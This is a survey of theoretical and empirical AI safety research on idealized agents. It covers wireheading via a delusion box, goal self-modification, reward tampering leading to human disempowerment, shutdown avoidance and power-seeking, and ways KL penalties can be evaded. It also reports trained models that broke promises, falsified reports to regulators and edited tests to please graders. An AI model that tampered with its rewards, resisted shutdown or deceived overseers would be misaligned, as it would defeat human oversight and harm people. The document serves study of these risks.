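Wyeth sees two ways forward for agents with limited computing power. One is to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, as logical induction does. He expects this to be hard, because it seems to require working through much of computational complexity theory, and the best current proposals outperform all polynomial-time methods only by taking exponential time. The other is to design algorithms with provably good properties without using such probabilities, as infra-Bayesianism does. He finds this more promising but doubts that it can provide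 a model of superintelligence in general, since a superintelligent system could have found better algorithms than the theorists did. The theory might then describe only the system that the theorists built, and only if they developed the theory far enough to serve as a blueprint.

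## Safety results that came out of the theory

AI safety researchers have used idealized agents for more than a decade to study how very capable machines might go wrong, even though nobody can build these agents. They have asked what such agents would do if they could fake their own percepts, rewrite their goals, take control of their rewards or stop people from switching them off. They have also designed idealized agents that provably avoid some of this behavior. A result is more likely to apply to a real machine if the argument needs only a competent agent, rather than a perfectly optimal one, and still works when the agent is part of its world.

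### The delusion box

A cleaning robot that earns rewards when its camera shows a clean floor could clean the floor or hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. Ring and Orseau model such shortcuts with a delusion box, which can alter every percept before the agent receives it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The program can leave the percepts alone or set every reward to 1.

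Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the maximum reward. A reward-maximizing agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

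If honest work earns 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. These figures are upper limits. If honest work earned 0.5 whether or not there was a box, a probability above 1/2 would be enough.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. A goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal. In their model, each step of delay halves the value of success. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes five, the agent prefers the box once the box's probability exceeds 1/32. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility from correct predictions, would set the box to produce a sequence it can easily predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which wants to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, has little use for the box, because it learns nothing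 from percepts it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments are not complete proofs. The arguments also assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists. AIXI may stop exploring before then, and a dogmatic prior could keep it away from the box forever. But any agent that maximizes reward and can see that the box would give it more reward has a reason to use the box, even if it doesn't plan perfectly.

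The Cartesian boundary doesn't protect against this, because the box is part of the environment and AIXI can represent it. Embedding the agent makes the problem worse. Ring and Orseau consider a special case where the environment may replace the agent's code with a simple program that earns nothing. An agent that has set the box to report a reward of 1 then only needs to keep its original code, so its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. It can still see the real world, because it fakes only the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, so they can't see danger.

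As a remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that the agent infer a model of the world and calculate utility from the state of that model instead of directly from its percepts. An agent that knew it had faked a picture of a clean floor would then infer that the floor was still dirty. This works only if the agent has a good model and its designers can identify a clean floor in that model.

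### When an agent preserves its own goals

An agent could also get maximum utility by changing what it counts as success. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would normally avoid this, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this argument holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

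In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that it earns 0.5 per step if it keeps playing properly. After the change it would have no reason to play well, and by its original standard it would earn 0.1. Ignoring the time it takes to type the command, three kinds of agent evaluate the choice as follows:

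| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee that its behavior will change? | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | not needed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ignorant | its present one | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Realistic | its present one | yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed on the assumption that their actions never affect them are typically ignorant, and AIXI is one such agent.

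Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, in all situations that actually arise. If an optimal policy chose a successor that would act worse after some possible percept, that choice would have lower value than keeping the current policy, so the current policy would not have been optimal. The successor must therefore be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor. Harmless changes remain possible, such as a rewrite that makes the same decisions faster.

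The proof depends on exact optimality. With discounting by $0.99^k$, a policy whose initial value is within 0.01 of the best could turn itself into a useless program after 459 steps, since less than 1% of the total weight remains. But even an agent that isn't exactly optimal has a reason to avoid changes to itself that would harm its present goals, as long as it judges the future by those goals and can foresee the effects of the changes.

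The guarantee is weaker for an embedded agent, because the proof assumes that percepts don't depend on the agent's code and that only the agent changes that code. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, so it doesn't solve Demski and Garrabrant's problem of robust delegation.

Goal preservation isn't always desirable. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its goals from people may rewrite itself to stop learning, and one that explores at random may remove the exploration. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the percepts that go into it, so a realistic chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports who won.

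### Why an agent might take control of its reward

Suppose people press a key to reward a robot whenever they are satisfied with its work. The robot can attribute the rewards to the people's satisfaction or to the key presses. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can refute the second explanation, because the robot only ever observes the reward that somebody sent. A capable agent would therefore have a reason to try pressing the key itself to see what happens.

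For example, satisfying people earns 0.8 per step. If the key is what matters, pressing it earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0. The robot gives the key hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and discounts by $0.99^k$. If it presses the key once and then does whatever works better, its expected value is

$$0.01\times0.1+0.99\times(0.1\times1+0.9\times0.8)\approx0.813,$$

which is more than the 0.8 for never trying. If the experiment succeeds, the robot has a reason to keep control of the key, and anyone who could take it away becomes a threat to future rewards. Cohen, who wrote the paper with Hutter and Osborne, concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably kill everyone.

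The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its unknown environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical process that delivers it.
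4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why intervening in the reward is impossible, then an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Some designs avoid one of these assumptions. An agent that only sees chess boards may strongly favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because a world consisting of a chess board is much simpler to describe than a world containing a computer that simulates one. With a short horizon, the agent expects to lose more reward from the experiment than it gains. If the robot cared equally about the next ten steps and nothing beyond, pressing the key would lower its expected total from 8 to 7.48. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter,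 2021) combines a short horizon with physical confinement. The agent and its human operator stay in a sealed room until the episode ends, so power over the outside world can't increase the reward the agent cares about.

None of the six assumptions requires perfect optimality, but together they require an agent more capable than the people trying to stop it. The agent needs only to take both explanations of its reward seriously, which doesn't require a universal prior. Cohen compares ruling out one explanation in advance to dogmatism. Embedding the agent in its world strengthens the argument, because the agent can then reach the hardware that delivers its reward.

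The most important objection is that training with rewards needn't produce an agent that tries to get rewards. A chess program might just try to win. Cohen replies that an agent that has to perform well in unfamiliar settings can't work this way. An agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of new video games must work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it. Critics answer that people don't pursue the brain's own reward signals above everything else, and Cohen responds that people have innate drives as well as learned ones.

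Cohen's reply is convincing for tasks in which the agent has to discover what earns a reward, but less so for everything else the agent does. Cohen expects an agent that has found this strategy useful in games to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. That is a prediction about how training generalizes, and researchers have begun to test it on trained models.

### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

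An agent need not care about reward hardware to have a reason to resist being switched off. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), studied agents in known environments with finitely many states, where each state has its own reward. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr].$$

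The average is over possible reward functions $R$. Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in corner A or corner B. It cares almost entirely about the long run. We assign rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the three final states in every possible order. In two of the six orders, shutting down has the highest reward, so the best policy is to shut down. In the other four, the best policy is to enter the room. The average reward for shutting down is about 0.53, while the better of the two corners averages about 0.77, so being in the room gives the agent more power.

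Turner and colleagues prove a general result about two actions that lead to separate regions the agent can't reach in any other way. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after the other, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. Since shutdown usually leads to a single unchanging state, most rearrangements favor avoiding it. The result isn't true by definition, because seeking power can be a detour. In an example from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than moving to one with a power of 2/3.

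*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the result from optimal policies to those that come within a margin of the best. In the example, a policy that fell 0.1 short of the best would still average 0.67 in the room, well above the 0.53 for shutting down.

But the theorem is about which policies are optimal, and training may not find one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimize reward, which is a warning against applying the theorem to trained systems. It also describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that depends less on optimizing the training reward. They argued that an agent that learns one of the many goals consistent with its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument still assumes that the agent pursues a goal effectively.

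Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad further argues that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't show what the agent will do, since it acts on the rewards it has. The number of arrangements that favor avoiding shutdown would matter if training were about equally likely to produce each one, but developers don't choose goals at random.

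One of Thorstad's objections replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example above, if Dreamland has eight states in which the agent counts sheep, the highest reward lies there in eight out of ten cases, so by the theorem, entering Dreamland is usually optimal. That would make the danger easy to remove. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But this reply gives up the assumption that all rearrangements of the rewards deserve equal consideration, which the shutdown argument also uses.

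*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that power, under several definitions, is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this predicts behavior better when agents have a chance to gain nearly absolute power. It takes no firm position on whether AI will seek power catastrophically, because AI might not be hard to align.

Turner's theorem treats shutdown as an ordinary state that can have the highest reward. If shutdown instead counts as death, which for AIXI is equivalent to a reward of 0 forever, then whether it is the best option depends on the scale of the other rewards. However those rewards are rearranged, shutdown is never the best option if they are all positive and always the best if they are all negative.

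### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to make an agent avoid disasters that its designers hadn't thought of. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value:

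$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it has kept.

Suppose a robot can clean a machine with the usual soap or with a new solvent. It has three models of what will happen:

| Model | Weight | Value of soap | Value of solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solvent works very well | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The solvent works fairly well | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
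| The solvent destroys the machine | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes expected value compares 0.49 for soap with 0.75 for the solvent, and uses the solvent. With $\beta=0.8$, the pessimistic robot keeps the first two models and compares worst cases of 0.5 for soap and 0.7 for the solvent, so it also uses the solvent. With $\beta=0.95$, it keeps all three models. The worst cases become 0.4 for soap and 0 for the solvent, so it uses soap.

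A pessimistic agent would learn very little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human. At each step, the agent randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, according to their current weights, and calculates what following the mentor would be worth if both models were correct. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. For example, if following the mentor seems to be worth 0.6, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 10%. It always defers if every option has a worst-case value of 0.

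Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

The safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. With probability at least

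$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world $\mu$. The proof uses a second world, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays 0 forever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

Until $E$ happens, both worlds predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent keeps, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. Leike and Hutter used nearly the same construction in their dogmatic prior, which keeps AIXI idle. Cohen and Hutter use the threat of punishment as a safeguard, and the mentor keeps their agent from being paralyzed by it.

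The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true world has a weight of 0.01, and $\mu_E$ takes 10 more bits to describe, so that $c_E$ is about 0.001. For a 99% guarantee, the agent can leave out models with a combined weight of at most about one in ten million. If it first watches the mentor for long enough to raise the weight of the true world to 0.5, this limit rises to about five in a million. The guarantee also stops covering an event once it has a precedent. If the mentor once switches off a security camera for repairs, "the camera goes off" is no longer unprecedented, although "the camera goes off when no repair is due" still is.

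Matching a mentor is a weaker standard than asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't make the agent's ruin inevitable. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering with rewards. If one model the agent considers plausible makes reward depend on people's real satisfaction, then tampering has a low worst-case value.

The guarantee requires the agent to find the exact worst-case optimum, which no practical method can do for a rich set of models. It also requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, which an agent smaller than its world can't expect. Some of the protection may still carry over to an embedded agent. Dropping an anvil on its own computer would normally be unprecedented, so a pessimistic agent would avoid it even without understanding that the computer produces its choices. But the agent isn't protected if radiation changes its decisions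 after it makes them.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers of language models commonly use a simpler safeguard. They first train a model to imitate human writing, then train it further with rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from the imitation. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

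where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\beta$ is now the imitator, and $a$ ranges over whole sequences of actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always does something the imitator would do once in 22,026 cases has a divergence of 10 nats. If the imitator would never do it, the divergence is infinite.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a new policy close to an imitator of a trusted person can fail to keep it close to the person when the imitator is a Bayesian learner. The person might never press a certain button, but limited data can't rule this out, so the imitator may assign pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A new policy that presses the button with the same probability has a divergence of 0 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person.

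The main theorem relies on the imitator's uncertainty about new situations. For every hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will switch to maximizing reward. The second hypothesis needs extra program code to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. If this takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, over all its later actions. The penalty per action is tiny if there are a million of them.

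More training data removes this opportunity very slowly. The agent can wait for any simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received these scores as rewards. Mixtral also served as the imitator. Instead of the usual penalty for each word, the agent had a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, but discarded one of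 the four because it had learned too little.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5 each time. The agent used most of its 20 nats at the beginning, because once the silence was established, Mixtral itself predicted that it would continue. The agent also changed its line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behavior but didn't have enough nats to maintain it fully. When another language model compared the transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

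Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this, so the agents had probably moved further from human behavior than their budgets suggested. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to a simple behavior while using little of its budget. It doesn't confirm that the policies with the highest rewards are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

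The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, so the practical risk depends on whether training finds it. A competent optimizer could find it without being perfect, and better optimization makes this more likely. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't interfere with the imitator or with how the penalty is calculated. An embedded agent might be able to do both, so the safeguard is less reliable for such an agent.

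Replacing the KL divergence with a limit on the total change in probabilities would be worse. Even with a perfect imitation of the trusted person, an agent under that limit would increase the probability only of the actions that maximize reward, which the safeguard should prevent.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 to pressing a button, and 0.98, 0.99 and 1 to carrying on. The imitator gives pressing the button a probability of 0 and carrying on a probability of 0.98. Otherwise, with probability 0.02, it asks for help. If one of the models is correct, a policy within the budget for this imitator is also within the budget for the real person.

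This repair requires the correct model of the person to be among the hypotheses, and nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it. The repair may also limit how far the agent can surpass the people it learns from. A group of ordinary models could replace the full set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible account of how the person would behave.

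## How far trained AI systems fit the idealized picture

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about ideal Bayesian imitators and then tested it on Mixtral, a neural network that nobody had designed to be Bayesian. Anyone who applies this theory to current AI similarly moves from an idealized agent to a trained network. Developers adjust billions of numerical weights until a network does well in training, rather than writing down an objective and having a program search for the action that maximizes it. What the finished network pursues, if anything, is an open question.

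### The sceptical case

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In its simplest form, the change is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,r\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid h),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is a small step size and $r$ is the reward for action $a$ after history $h$. The reward determines how much the weights change, but the network need never observe it. AIXI, by contrast, receives a reward in every percept and plans to get more.

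A network can earn high rewards without a concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits this point to Turner. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical model of training, describes the extreme case of a network that has memorized a good action for every training environment. In a less extreme case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run right. A theorem about coin-maximizers would describe the agent's behavior in training but mispredict it once somebody moved the coin.

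A sceptic can also argue that calling a network an optimal agent is uninformative. Every policy is optimal for some objective, such as one that gives a reward of 1 as long as the agent follows that policy. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can even make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. One can therefore describe a chatbot as AIXI with a peculiar prior, but nobody can predict anything from that description unless the prior is specified in advance. Orseau and Ring's definition, which embeds the agent in its world, doesn't help, because it also picks out the best program, which training may not find.

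*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests describing trained systems instead as collections of cognitive patterns. Each pattern spreads in training to the extent that it causes behavior that gets the pattern selected. How common it becomes also depends on how likely it was beforehand. A "motivation" in this model can be as small as a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code, and the system need not have any long-term goal.

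To answer the sceptic, defenders of the theory need evidence that training makes networks more like the ideal agent, or that a competent network must have some of the ideal agent's structure, however it became competent.

### Networks trained on random programs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the earliest working approximation of AIXI, which followed AIXI's formula closely. It replaced the mixture over all computable environments with a mixture over models that predict each bit from a limited number of recent ones. The agent sampled possible futures and concentrated on the promising ones instead of searching them all. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*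 (2022) made it easier to give such an agent background knowledge. People designed these programs to resemble AIXI, so they are weak evidence about systems that get their behavior from training.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Grau-Moya and colleagues, provides more relevant evidence. They trained standard neural networks to predict the output of random programs running on universal machines. The training procedure did not include Bayes's rule, but there is a simple reason the networks might learn to approximate it.

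Suppose the training data consist of many sequences of coin tosses. Half come from a coin that lands heads three times out of four, and half from a coin that lands tails three times out of four. Among sequences that start with two heads, nine in ten come from the first coin, so the next toss is heads with probability

$$0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.7.$$

A network that minimizes its average prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result, must output 0.7. A Bayesian who gives the two coins equal initial weights reaches the same answer. If random programs generate the data, the corresponding mixture is Solomonoff's, except that the programs' length and running time are limited. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that training on such data can teach networks general strategies for prediction.

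Real networks only approximate this result. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds under approximation, including when the network has seen only finitely many training sequences. Even small errors add up. For a source with a weight of $2^{-20}$, Solomonoff's bound limits the total squared error over an infinite binary sequence to about 13.9. A network whose probability for a one is always off by 0.01 exceeds this limit after about 70,000 steps, and its total error keeps growing.

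Trained networks may also lack Solomonoff's guarantee for rare sources. His proof requires the mixture to give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. A network could fall far short of this for a source that generates one in a million training sequences, and its average error would barely change. Its designers could therefore see excellent training results without having any guarantee for that source.

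*Solomonoff induction* notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff's method to help explain modern deep learning, but it questions the method as an ideal for machine learning. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learning method works without assumptions about its data. On this view, a network that predicts well does so partly because its built-in biases suit the data. This is compatible with the coin example, in which the network learns the prior from its training data. A language model likewise learns a prior suited to human writing and computer code, which can differ greatly from AIXI's prior over all computable environments.

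### From competence to a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that a researcher can recover this model from the agent's choices. Unlike the argument about prediction, this result doesn't depend on how the agent was trained.

Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.2, and a researcher wants to know whether a robot has learned this. The robot must pull the lever 100 times, resetting the door after each pull. Before it starts, it must press a red button to bet that the door will open at most $k$ times or a blue button to bet that it will open more than $k$ times. It succeeds if its bet is correct. A competent robot presses blue when $k$ is small and red when $k$ is large, switching at about $k=20$. The researcher can then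 divide 20 by 100 to estimate the lever's probability, although the robot never reported one.

The theorem allows for mistakes. For every goal made up of at most $n$ successive subgoals, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

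$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The 100 pulls correspond to $n=201$, because each pull takes two subgoals and the bet takes one. With $\delta=0.1$, the error for the lever is at most about 0.042. This limit rises only to about 0.057 for an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent. The length of the goals matters more, since goals 100 times as long reduce the limit to a tenth. The theorem gives no useful bound for an agent that pursues only immediate goals, because such an agent can choose well without knowing these probabilities.

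This is a good answer to the claim that a capable network might be only a collection of reflexes. Richens and colleagues add that the agent's internal activations must encode the model, because those activations determine its choices. But encoding is a weak requirement. An enormous table of good actions for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, since a researcher could recover the probabilities from its entries. The theorem also doesn't show what the agent wants, since the robot can use its knowledge of the lever for any purpose.

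The proof keeps the Cartesian boundary, so nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses. The environment must also have finitely many states, follow fixed probabilities and be fully visible to the agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes traps. An anvil that could destroy the agent's computer would violate this condition, so the theorem doesn't show that a competent agent understands the physical basis of its own decisions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that randomize, but both extensions still treat the agent as separate from its environment.

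Researchers could apply the same method to the missing case by offering a language agent bets about events that affect its own computer, such as whether it will finish a task after its memory limit is halved. Accurate bets would be evidence that the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. But the agent might bet accurately because of what it learned from text about other computers, so the tests would need to include faults specific to its own machine.

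The theorem implies that a model must exist but doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) accepts the theorem's conclusion but trains language models directly to predict how an agent's environment will respond. It argues that research on language agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions and neglected this ability.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

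AIXI predicts its percepts but takes its actions as given. A foundation model, a large network trained to predict a broad range of data, can predict both in the same way. The record of an AI agent's work might be a single stream of text containing a command, the computer's reply and the next command, and the network assigns a probability to each piece. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that foundation models therefore resemble its embedded agents, which also predict their own actions as well as everything else. The resemblance extends beyond text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) counts networks that jointly predict observations and actions as world models, and describes how recent systems make the distinction between simulating a world and acting in it less clear.

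If this argument is right, theories of embedded agents describe current systems better than AIXI does, and some of those theories' difficulties become more relevant. Wyeth and Hutter proved that an agent with a single mixture over actions and percepts can lose AIXI's guarantee of learning. A network that predicts both in one stream has no obvious protection against similar failures.

Trained AI systems resemble the idealized agents more in how they predict than in how they choose. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory predict what would follow from each action, then take the action with the highest expected reward. A language model draws its next action from its own predictions. If it has learned to imitate people who make mistakes, it will make similar mistakes, even if it could predict the consequences. Any tendency to choose actions for their rewards has to come from further training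 or from a program that searches over the model's predictions. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the model's actions without training its predictions of percepts, so it can change how the model acts without improving its picture of the world.

### An experiment on what models want to please

It is hard to tell from a model's good behavior whether reinforcement learning has made it a reward-maximizer. If a model writes code that its users want and its grader also rewards, it could be trying to help the users or to earn the reward. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separate these explanations by changing what the model believes.

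They generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer explicit loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Højmark and colleagues train one copy of the model on each version, then give both copies the same programming tasks. If $R_1$ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and $R_2$ the rate when users do, the result is

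$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive number means the model agrees with the grader. Using odds makes it possible to compare common behaviors with rare ones.

The documents have to give the two authorities conflicting preferences because a model may otherwise assume that they agree. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might then recognize the test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

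Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model had leaned that way before this training.

They then tested four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The trend was clear in short Python exercises but mixed in some other tasks.

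Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

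Swapping the two authorities' preferences changed the odds that the model broke a promise by a factor of about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The method also gave these models higher scores. The average shift in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5.

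These results are hard to explain if the late o3 model had only memorized good actions, because its actions changed with its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also describe how suppressing an internal representation of the grader in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases this tendency is weaker, because it comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Perhaps the o3 run was unusual, but Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result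 on a new model may reflect a poor setup. A useful control would be to train a version of Olmo to cheat on its tests and see whether the method detects the change. If it does, the negative result for the ordinary version would be much more convincing.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A theory of training would help predict which runs produce such models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple form, the equation implies that the average level of a trait changes in proportion to how strongly the trait and reward vary together (their covariance).

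Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts receive an average reward of 0.8, while the others average 0.5. The covariance between this reasoning and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027. Once half the attempts contain such reasoning, the covariance is 0.075 and the reasoning spreads faster. If no attempt contains it, the covariance is zero and training cannot reinforce it.

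Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the reward. In a simulation with a small table of possible actions, reward depended only on an action's quality, but traits that tended to accompany high quality still became more common. Reasoning about graders could spread in the same way if careful attempts included more of it. An increase in such reasoning during training therefore doesn't show that it helped earn reward.

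*Physics of RL* examines when reward-seeking would win against skills that are specific to one environment. Let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about reward, $u$ its average reward when it does, and $v$ its average reward when it relies on a local skill. Its expected reward is

$$pu+(1-p)v.$$

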